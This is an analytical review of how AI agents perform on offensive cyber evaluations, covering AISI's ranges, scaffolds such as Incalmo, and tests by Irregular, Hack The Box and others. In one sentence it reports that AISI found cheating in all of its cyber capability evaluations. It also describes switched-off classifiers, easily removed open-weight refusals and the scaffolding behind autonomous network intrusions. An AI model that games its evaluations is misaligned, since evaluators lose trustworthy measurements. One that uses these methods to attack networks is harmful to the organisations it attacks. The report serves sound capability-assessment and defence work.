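In November 2025 the estimated doubling time for the horizon was eight months. In February 2026 AISI lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) first appeared. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

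At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview, which appeared well under a year after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at the suite's tasks of eight hours or more. But there are only six such tasks, the longest takes 12 hours, and their lengths are uncertain because AISI had few human timings for them. Mythos Preview failed none of the six, so they can't show at what length it would start to fail.

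Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI system. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Yet with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks, so most of those failures must have been on tasks that a human expert would finish in less than eight hours.

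The token cap also affects the results. AISI chose a low cap to keep models comparable over time, and without it success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. But AISI and Irregular had found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before, so a fixed low cap holds back newer models more than older ones. The Decoder's *Standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that AISI now regards the estimated doubling rate as partly a result of the budget testers choose.

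The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model from before Mythos Preview is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar estimate of 4.2 months. The evidence for rapid progress on single tasks is therefore fairly strong, though the exact rate is uncertain.

None of these doubling times measures intrusions. AISI used self-contained tasks and left out its cyber ranges because it had only two. A model's horizon could double on single tasks without doubling on whole attacks.

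### Problems with the tests

When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer shows which of them is better. OpenAI has retired two earlier tests for this reason, a set of CTF tasks and a web vulnerability benchmark called CVE-Bench. Epoch AI found that this saturation had also confused the debate about Mythos Preview in spring 2026, because the model looked little better than GPT-5.5 on the benchmarks then in use. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was in fact close to GPT-5.5. After adding newer, harder tests to the comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The uncertainty was large, with a range of three to 13 months for Mythos Preview.

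Faults in a test can also make scores level off below 100%. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 old vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI found that about 5% of its descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, and replaced that check with another AI agent. This probably made the scores more accurate, but they now depend on a second model's judgement.

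Contamination worsens as a benchmark ages. Zhang and colleagues chose contest tasks from 2022 to 2024, and nearly half of them were newer than the training data of almost every model they tested. The training data of later models may include published solutions to those tasks. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave their agents web search and filtered out known solutions, but the filter doesn't affect what a model learned in training. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

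New vulnerabilities and private programs avoid much of the contamination, but only for a while. OpenAI's set from June to August 2026 will no longer be new to any model whose training data extends past that summer.

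## Tests of whole attack chains on undefended networks

Most early tests of AI hacking systems involved only a single machine, even when the task had several steps. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested them on networks. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built MHBench, a collection of 40 emulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. An attacker has to gain a foothold in one of these networks, find out which machines it can reach from there, and move from machine to machine until it reaches something valuable.

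### Models alone and with an execution layer

The goal is to steal key files in ten of the networks and to take full control of key machines in the other thirty. One network is modeled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In that breach, the attackers entered two web servers through a published flaw, found passwords on one of them and copied data from 48 databases. The other networks also contain known weaknesses, such as unpatched software or a password stored in plain text, so an attacker needs no zero-days.

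A run counts as a success if the attacker obtains any one of the network's critical assets. In the Equifax network, data from a single database is enough.

The team first tried existing systems on ten of the networks, with models that included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these systems let a model issue commands directly. The only one to make any progress was a command-line scaffold whose instructions the team had written with a security expert. With Sonnet 4, it copied data from one of the Equifax database servers, and with either Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, it got part of the data from a simpler, chain-shaped network. Across all 40 networks, the scaffold with Sonnet 4 succeeded in three.

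The causes of many failures are visible in the logs. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the tasks this scaffold attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and it carried out no more than 30% of its tasks successfully. When a break-in did work, Sonnet 4 often kept using the exploit to control the machine instead of installing something more dependable. Reaching each further machine then required every earlier exploit to work again, so small failure rates compounded, in line with the product rule. The record of the attack also grew long. In one run, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens of text, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command. The researchers think such long records make it hard for a model to keep to its plan.

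Incalmo, the team's own scaffold, takes most of this work away from the model. The model chooses among five kinds of action: scanning, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. Conventional programs then carry out the choice, using exploits from a library. Other programs keep a record of the network, maintain the connections to captured machines and work out which routes to a target are open. With Sonnet 4 as the model, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. In the Equifax network, the model first took over a web server that didn't help it get any further. It then tried the other web server, found passwords there and copied data from all 48 databases.

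The model was the same in both tests, so the increase from three networks to 37 came from the software around it. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo. But language models did badly when the researchers had them, rather than conventional programs, carry out the five kinds of action. Mamun and colleagues object that a layer like this hides how an agent copes with faulty commands and errors, which is where many agents fail in practice. The objection is fair if the question is what a model can do by itself, but it matters less to a firm with an unpatched server, because Incalmo's code is public and criminals can write similar software.

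Incalmo handled low-level work and also made planning easier. Its program for finding open routes can recommend the next step, and choosing among five actions is much easier than choosing among all possible commands. This may be why Sonnet 4 looked like a competent planner here, while the models in Mamun's tests did far worse without an expert's plan.

Newer models may need less of this help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a rerun of eight MHBench scenarios in April 2026, with no defenders and a 60-minute limit. Of the two models compared, only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack. It completed the whole chain in at least two scenarios, including a 30-machine network where Sonnet 4 had failed in the first tests of 2025. Differences in the software around the models may explain part of the improvement.

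### A test on a realistic exercise network

MHBench's networks are realistic in outline, but researchers built them to test AI. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) reports a small trial on a network that Singapore's armed forces had used to train human defenders. The network had 11 servers, 30 office computers and five network appliances, divided into four zones.

The researchers tried Cochise, a tool that specialises in attacks on networks of several machines, and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. Both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each tool had three runs, which lasted between 2 and 5.5 hours before infrastructure faults ended them.

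| Stage | Cochise | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Initial access | Failed in all runs | Succeeded in all runs |
| Work on the first captured machine | Not reached | Failed in all runs |
| Lateral movement | Not reached | Not reached |

Tung and colleagues blame poor judgement more than poor memory, because both tools kept track of what they had learned through a long reconnaissance, which earlier tools had often failed to do. Cochise ruled out a possible exploit without trying it, because the software's version number did not match, and spent its time on minor flaws in one web server. OpenHands lost its connection to the captured machine eight times over the three runs. Each time it broke in again and carried on exploring, whereas a skilled human would first have made the connection stable. It also searched only one part of the internal network for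 further targets.

No human attempted the same task under the same conditions, so these comparisons rest on the researchers' opinion of what a skilled tester would have done. There were also only six runs, all of one model, and some might have got further if the infrastructure had not failed. Still, OpenHands never moved beyond its first machine, although it had hours to do so.

Tung and colleagues then built AEGIS, a system that prepares attacks for training exercises. It has full administrator access to the network, which no ordinary attacker has, so it can list the software on every machine and test each exploit separately before joining them into a route. With Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), it produced attack routes that participants in the exercise rated as comparable to those of human experts. The experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two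 routes. As with Incalmo, a model that would probably have failed alone could assemble a whole attack when other software supplied missing information and checked each step.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its two main ranges to test models with much less help. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

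An agent in The Last Ones starts with access to the network but no credentials, according to The Decoder. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords and move between machines by itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent learns whether it has finished the task but gets no signal of progress. This makes the test closer to a real intrusion than one in which the attacker collects a flag after every stage.

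AISI allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests and has developers' cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate systems that detect and block hacking requests. The results therefore show what a model can do without its usual safeguards, for example if someone stole it or found a way around them. An ordinary customer making the same request would often get a refusal.

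AISI published its first full set of results in March 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. No model finished, though the best single run, with a larger budget, reached 22 steps.

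Counting steps makes that run look closer to success than it was. AISI then estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours, and the 22 completed steps about six. So the run completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated work. The ten steps it missed would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the others.

The models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

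### How the token budget changes the result

AISI also found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of completed steps on The Last Ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. An attacker needs no technical skill to get this improvement and only has to pay for a longer run.

Opus 4.6's returns from additional tokens shrank quickly. Its average rose from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to 16 at 100 million, or just under two extra steps for each doubling of the budget. At that rate, averaging all 32 steps would take nearly 40 billion tokens. One such run would cost more than $30,000 at AISI's later estimate of $85 per 100 million tokens. The trend might not hold that far, but there was no need to test it, because within two months a newer model finished the range with the original budget of 100 million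 tokens.

In March, AISI saw no sign of a plateau, but in June McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, reported one in two of the five models they analysed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off by 100 million tokens, while the other three were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it got stuck early and never recovered, and Mythos Preview probably did because it had already completed most of the range.

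Levelling off was defined strictly, so that one additional step in any of a model's five runs during the second half of the budget would have counted as continued growth. So neither model's runs made any progress between 50 million and 100 million tokens. The version of Mythos Preview in this analysis was newer than the one AISI had tested in April, whose progress was still rising at the limit. The newer version's remaining failures therefore look like runs that got stuck, and a larger budget alone might not have fixed them. A different scaffold might have, since an agent can get stuck because of how the software around it stores and summarises its work.

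An attacker with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to make one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on benchmarks in software, mathematics and medicine. Splitting the budget helped most with separate questions, such as medical ones, and least with tasks where the model's actions change an environment that it keeps working in. An intrusion is the second kind of task, because a new attempt loses the progress made in the previous one, but they did not run the comparison on The Last Ones.

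### Full completions since April 2026

The table starts with AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, the first in which a model finished The Last Ones. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and developers often produce several before and after a release. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, roughly the range of underlying success rates consistent with the result.

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
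|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
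| July 2026 | Best closed model, unnamed | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

Ten runs are too few to rank most of these models. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same underlying success rate, a gap of at least three runs would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The two results for GPT-5.5 differ by only one run, which is not evidence of a change. The table does show that each of these models could sometimes finish the attack, which no model had managed in March.

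Cooling Tower gives better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The April version could not complete that range. AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack such equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range three times. AISI concluded that estimates of what a model can do may need revising even when its developer has not released a new model.

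Other developers caught up faster than Anthropic had expected. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI reported GPT-5.5's first two completions before the end of April.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by July. It does not name the four, but the best two finished six and seven of their ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. If that average belongs to the same two models, their failed runs stopped on average between steps 20 and 23. The failed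 runs of the first Mythos Preview had averaged about 18 steps, and the best run in March had ended at step 22. Some of the hardest steps therefore probably lie in the last third of the attack, where even the strongest models sometimes failed.

### Open-weight models and the cost of a run

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block requests and ban accounts. None of this is possible once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, and the refusals trained into it are often easy to remove. Defenders can therefore use the time between a closed model first completing a whole attack chain and an open-weight model doing so to prepare.

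In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On single tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, was five months behind on single tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

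Both open models trailed further on whole attacks than on single tasks, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stopped making progress. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill that a step needed or because they could not sustain a long plan.

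Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap a few weeks later. It came out on 16 July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced. UK AISI and CAISI reported that it had finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The institutes tested it before Moonshot released its weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

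Kimi K3's single completion makes the lag between closed and open-weight models look shorter than it was. The model reached step 17 on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, which had appeared five months earlier. Open-weight models were also still well behind in July in how often they finished. Kimi K3 finished once and the best closed model seven times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

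Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones even though it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing against Chrome's V8 engine. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Finishing The Last Ones evidently does not require writing a full browser exploit. A patient attacker with modest exploit skills may be able to compromise a network with old software and badly stored passwords, and such networks are common.

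AISI also estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table lists no completions by these four models, so these are costs per attempt, not per success. A model that cost $85 a run and finished three runs in ten would cost an average of about $280 per completed attack. An expert working for 20 hours would cost more than that at any rate above $14 an hour.

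One run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker using V4-Pro can afford many more failed runs. If each run independently had a 2% chance of finishing the attack chain, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76% of the time. But repeated runs may never succeed if the model stalls early at the same obstacle each time, as V4-Pro's average on The Last Ones suggests it does.

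### What the ranges leave out

From Mythos Preview's first completions, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had given it network access. Real networks can be harder to attack than The Last Ones in several ways.

The most obvious limitation is that nobody defends the range. It has no security staff and no software that blocks suspicious activity, so an action that would set off an alarm in a real company has no consequences for the agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, argues that tests should include active defenders for this reason. AISI also said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It planned new ones with monitoring and real-time response to attacks.

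Range designers, like the designers of CTF tasks, also make sure that an attack is possible. The Last Ones contains a complete planned route. A real network of the same size may have no such route, or only one that depends on an undiscovered flaw. Mamun and colleagues make this point about AISI's ranges, noting that in practice an attacker has no guarantee of finding enough vulnerabilities. The Singapore exercise network also had an intended route, but it was larger and its designers had built it to challenge people. Sonnet 4.5 did not get beyond the first machine.

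Some features of the ranges instead make models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. AISI uses a simple scaffold, while Incalmo showed how much a purpose-built one can help. Nobody helps an agent that gets stuck. An attacker can also use more than 100 million tokens, which would have helped three of the five models in the June analysis.

Finally, the ranges start after the attacker has reached the network, so they don't test initial access. That stage can be difficult, and Cochise failed at it in all three of its runs in Singapore. But an agent can sometimes build on another attacker's work. RAND saw one AI model continue from a system that a different model had already broken into, which saved time and money.

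## The same models on single tasks and on whole attacks

AISI's results suggest that models mastered single tasks before whole attacks, but the size of the gap is hard to judge because the single tasks and the ranges had different token budgets. Irregular made a cleaner comparison in September 2026 by giving both kinds of task to the same two models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

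### Irregular's tests of two OpenAI models

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports three sets of tests. The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks in three areas: attacks on a simulated network, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion, which generally means getting past the tools that detect or block an attacker. In each of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios, the model has to carry an attack through several stages, plan ahead and recover from failures. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives a goal that testers can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find or laid out a route to the goal.

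| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

The average success rate on the scenarios more than doubled from Sol to Astra. Scores on the single network and exploitation tasks changed much less, because Sol's 94% and 85% left little room to improve. Single tasks had been a better measure a year earlier. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models solved almost none of the company's hard single tasks until mid-2025, but about 60% by late autumn.

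The scenario average depends on how many scenarios a model can finish and how reliably it finishes them. OpenAI reports that Sol finished six of the ten scenarios at least once and Astra finished nine. If every scenario counts equally, Sol succeeded in about 45% of its attempts at those six, and Astra in about 66% of its attempts at those nine. The increase in scenarios finished and the increase in reliability contributed about equally to the doubling of the average.

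The product rule alone could account for Sol's results. A chain of eight steps with an 85% chance of success at each would succeed 27% of the time, which matches Sol's scenario score. But the same calculation would give Astra, which had perfect scores on network and exploitation tasks, a 100% success rate on any chain of such tasks, and Astra failed 41% of the time. Some of those failures may come from errors too rare to show up in a small set of tasks, since a 97% success rate at each of 17 steps would give about 60% overall. The scenarios may also contain harder steps than the single tasks do, or Astra may have failed at planning and recovery, which the single tasks hardly test. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues for testing whole scenarios because tests of separate tasks hide failures in fitting the parts together.

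Astra's evasion score was almost the same as Sol's. Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so both tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks, and more attempts would not have brought its evasion score close to 100%. Evasion may not have improved because it gives a model poor feedback. There are too few evasion tasks to be sure that the skill has stalled. But the scenario score doubled without any gain in evasion, so the improvement probably matters most on networks that nobody monitors closely.

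### Results on real software and hardware

A model working on a CTF task knows that a solution exists, and FrontierCyber removes that advantage. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says the targets include mobile devices, databases and networks with their real-world defences in place. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. OpenAI also reports Irregular's estimate that each success across all three sets of tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

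Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions, and below Elite they were not very accurate. Sol did about equally well at Easy, Medium and Hard, and Astra did better at Hard than at Medium. The lack of any success at Elite is also limited evidence, because there are only seven Elite challenges. A model able to solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. But if Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing them all.

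In one of the successful attacks, Astra found a new flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that let it run its own code with the database server's privileges. In another, it did the same with the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

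These three examples demonstrate component skills under realistic conditions. They show that Astra can find its own way into a real product, which many CTF tasks can't show. But taking over a database server is only one stage of an attack on the company that owns it, and none of the examples continued into the rest of a network.

Irregular has a commercial interest in tests like these. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* presents a proprietary set of tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and argues that developers need harder tests because models now pass most of the existing ones. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the Astra assessment and thanks the company for its commitment to testing. Outsiders can't rerun the tests or check how hard the tasks are, though keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Some of the findings,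 such as the flat evasion score and the failures on hardened targets, do little to promote OpenAI's model. The comparison between Sol and Astra is probably more reliable than any single percentage, since both models faced the same tasks.

### Hacking contests between AI and human teams

Writers use two sets of results from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, to contrast simple and complex tasks. The earlier set comes from a contest it held in March 2025 with Palisade Research, an AI research group. *AI vs Human* (2025), Hack The Box's April account of the contest, reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges and a sixth solved 18. The best AI team came 20th out of 403 registered teams. Only 19 of about 150 active human teams solved all 20 challenges.

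In December, Hack The Box (2025) described the same contest differently in a press release. It called the 19 solved challenges easy, one-step problems and said humans had "far outperformed" the AI teams on the final multi-step challenges. But the April account mentions only one challenge that no AI team solved. Hack The Box didn't know why they had failed, but guessed that the challenge required reading a running program's memory or unscrambling deliberately disguised code. Neither would make it a test of a multi-stage attack. The press release also announced a new product, a cyber range for testing AI agents on complex tasks, so the company had a reason to stress their weakness there.

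The contest is therefore good evidence that AI teams could solve separate cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles in early 2025, but very weak evidence about longer attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 19 challenges in this contest but none at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifying round, which are both much harder. In a larger Hack The Box contest that year, many of the 62 challenges involved interacting with outside machines, which The Decoder describes as a significant hurdle for the AI agents.

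The later contest, NeuroGrid, ran for 72 hours in November 2025 and had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's March 2026 report on it covers 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams. People supervised the AI teams, so the results don't meet the condition that no human acts during the run, but they help show what a person can achieve with AI.

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives the AI teams a solve rate 3.2 times that of the human teams. The company got this figure by averaging the ratios for individual challenges. This method can exaggerate an advantage on challenges that few teams solved, because 5% against 1% counts as a fivefold lead and 80% against 40% only as a twofold one. In a simpler comparison of teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human teams 16%.

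The AI teams' lead was smaller among the best teams. In the top 5%, their solve rate was 1.69 times that of the human teams. Their lead was also smaller on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, and there were three that no AI team solved. The top AI teams were about four times as fast as the top human teams. Across all teams, Hack The Box puts the AI teams 43% ahead on speed, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average.

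So in late 2025, expert humans still had an edge on the hardest single puzzles, even over AI teams with human supervisors. But NeuroGrid did not compare single tasks with whole attacks. It also took place five months before any model finished The Last Ones, so it can't show whether humans have kept that edge.

### CAIBench and the claim that single-task scores mislead

Mamun and colleagues cite one benchmark as proof that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a whole operation. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines several existing tests with new ones. Four of the models tested have scores on both the single-puzzle tests and the cyber ranges. The table also gives their scores on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice security quiz.

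| Model | CyberMetric quiz | Base (23 easier puzzles) | Cybench puzzles | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no result | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| alias1 | 89% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 67% | 14% | 30% |

All four models scored higher on the ranges than on the Cybench puzzles, and GPT-5 scored more than twice as high. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models had mastered single tasks but couldn't combine them. Three of the models did fit that pattern on the easier puzzles, scoring 17 to 37 percentage points lower on the ranges, but GPT-5 scored about the same on both. The drop may just reflect how easy those puzzles are.

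The ranking of the models gives the claim a little more support. GPT-5 came last on the easier puzzles and first on the ranges, so anyone going by the puzzle scores alone would have picked the wrong model. But GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by only one range out of ten. The tests also used different agents, and the models could take up to 200 turns on the ranges but only 100 on the puzzles.

The ranges are much less demanding than AISI's. A typical one involves breaking into a web service, guessing or finding a password and gaining higher privileges. None of the ten has lateral movement in its list of techniques, although Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe the ranges as tests of attacks across several machines. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on half of the ranges, but it never finished The Last Ones and never got past the first machine in the Singapore exercise network. Testers call exercises of very different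 difficulty "cyber ranges", so scores from different ranges can't be compared directly.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found a large gap between knowing about hacking and doing it. Their own model, alias1, answered 89% of the quiz questions correctly but solved only 31% of the Cybench puzzles. They also report success rates of 20–40% in contests where each side had to attack the other's machines while defending its own. These rates are the share of matches won, and a draw counts as a win for neither side, so two flawless agents could draw every match and both score zero. The low percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well either side could attack. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which builds the alias models and the scaffold used in the tests.

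CAIBench doesn't establish what Mamun and colleagues cite it for, but other evidence, such as Astra's failures on Irregular's scenarios, supports the same claim. Single-task scores can also be too pessimistic. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones despite not achieving code execution on any flaw in ExploitBench. *PACEbench*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, has a better design for this question because it tests seven models on single flaws, chains of flaws and defended targets within one benchmark. The models struggled with the more complex scenarios, but they were older, and Astra's results show how quickly scores on long tasks can change.

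### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The difference between component skills and whole attacks also matters for how developers classify their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

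A model can reach that level in either of two ways. It can identify and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack against hardened targets, given only a general goal. The first is a component skill at its most advanced, while the second requires every stage of an attack.

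On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a reason that closely follows the zero-day condition. OpenAI concluded that Astra, given suitable tools, could discover new flaws in a wide range of strongly protected software and write working exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. The supporting evidence also concerns finding and exploiting flaws, and includes ExploitBench and expert-supervised tests on a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser test, Astra's exploit could run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. While working on 20 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra also found two unknown ones and used them in an attack.

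This is strong evidence that Astra can develop serious zero-day exploits without expert guidance. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" hardened systems, since OpenAI describes only two such targets in its expert-supervised tests. Irregular tested Astra on far more targets, and it found zero-days in several of them but had no success against fully hardened ones. Different test conditions may explain this, since OpenAI gave Astra web access as well as source code, while Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet.

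The same evidence gives little support for the end-to-end condition. Neither of OpenAI's two expert-supervised tests required Astra to enter a hardened network, move through it and reach an objective. Irregular's scenarios come closest, but the published results don't identify them as hardened targets. Astra's evasion score of 52% also suggests it would have trouble on a network with good monitoring. So the Critical designation shouldn't be read as a finding that Astra can carry out whole attacks on hardened networks by itself.

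It makes sense to let either condition suffice. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes vulnerability research and exploit development as only one of the capabilities a full operation needs, but for some attackers it is the one they lack. An experienced group that can already move through networks would gain a lot from a cheap supply of zero-days. OpenAI's threat scenarios also include a wormable exploit, which spreads from machine to machine without further direction and would let an attacker do widespread harm with little of the usual work inside each network. A small group that can't move through networks itself would benefit much more from a model that met the end-to-end condition.

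## Tests against hardened and defended networks

After the April 2026 tests, AISI claimed only that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit systems with "weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It advised companies to install updates, restrict access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. In December, AISI published results from a much better protected network, which two newer models broke into in every run they completed.

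### What hardening and active defence do

Hardening a network means configuring it so that an attacker has fewer ways forward. The architects' firm could install the update for its remote-access service, remove the administrator's password from the machine at the edge of the network, and make sure nobody can get from a bookkeeper's laptop to the login server. Measures like these also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has reported yet, because an attacker who takes over one machine can't easily reach the next. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Frontier AI* (2026), calls effective security controls the best line of defence as new vulnerabilities keep appearing.

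Active defence means that people or automated systems notice an attack and respond to it. They might disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or block an account. Large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that monitors and investigates alerts.

Hardening makes each step of an attack less likely to work, while active defence adds the risk that a failed attempt will be noticed and the attack stopped. Suppose an attacker faces one difficult step and can make up to 3,000 independent attempts. The table gives the chance of getting past that step, with and without a defender who has a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt and ending the attack.

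| Chance that one try works | Nobody watching | Defender watching |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9% |

Making the step ten times harder barely protects the unwatched network, but on the watched one it cuts the attacker's chance of success from a half to less than a tenth. The numbers are invented, and real attempts are rarely independent, but the example illustrates why a result on one kind of network isn't enough to predict what would happen on the other. A model that gets through strong controls after hundreds of failures might be caught early on a watched network, and a model that avoids detection might never get through the controls.

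### The Zero Energy range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture.

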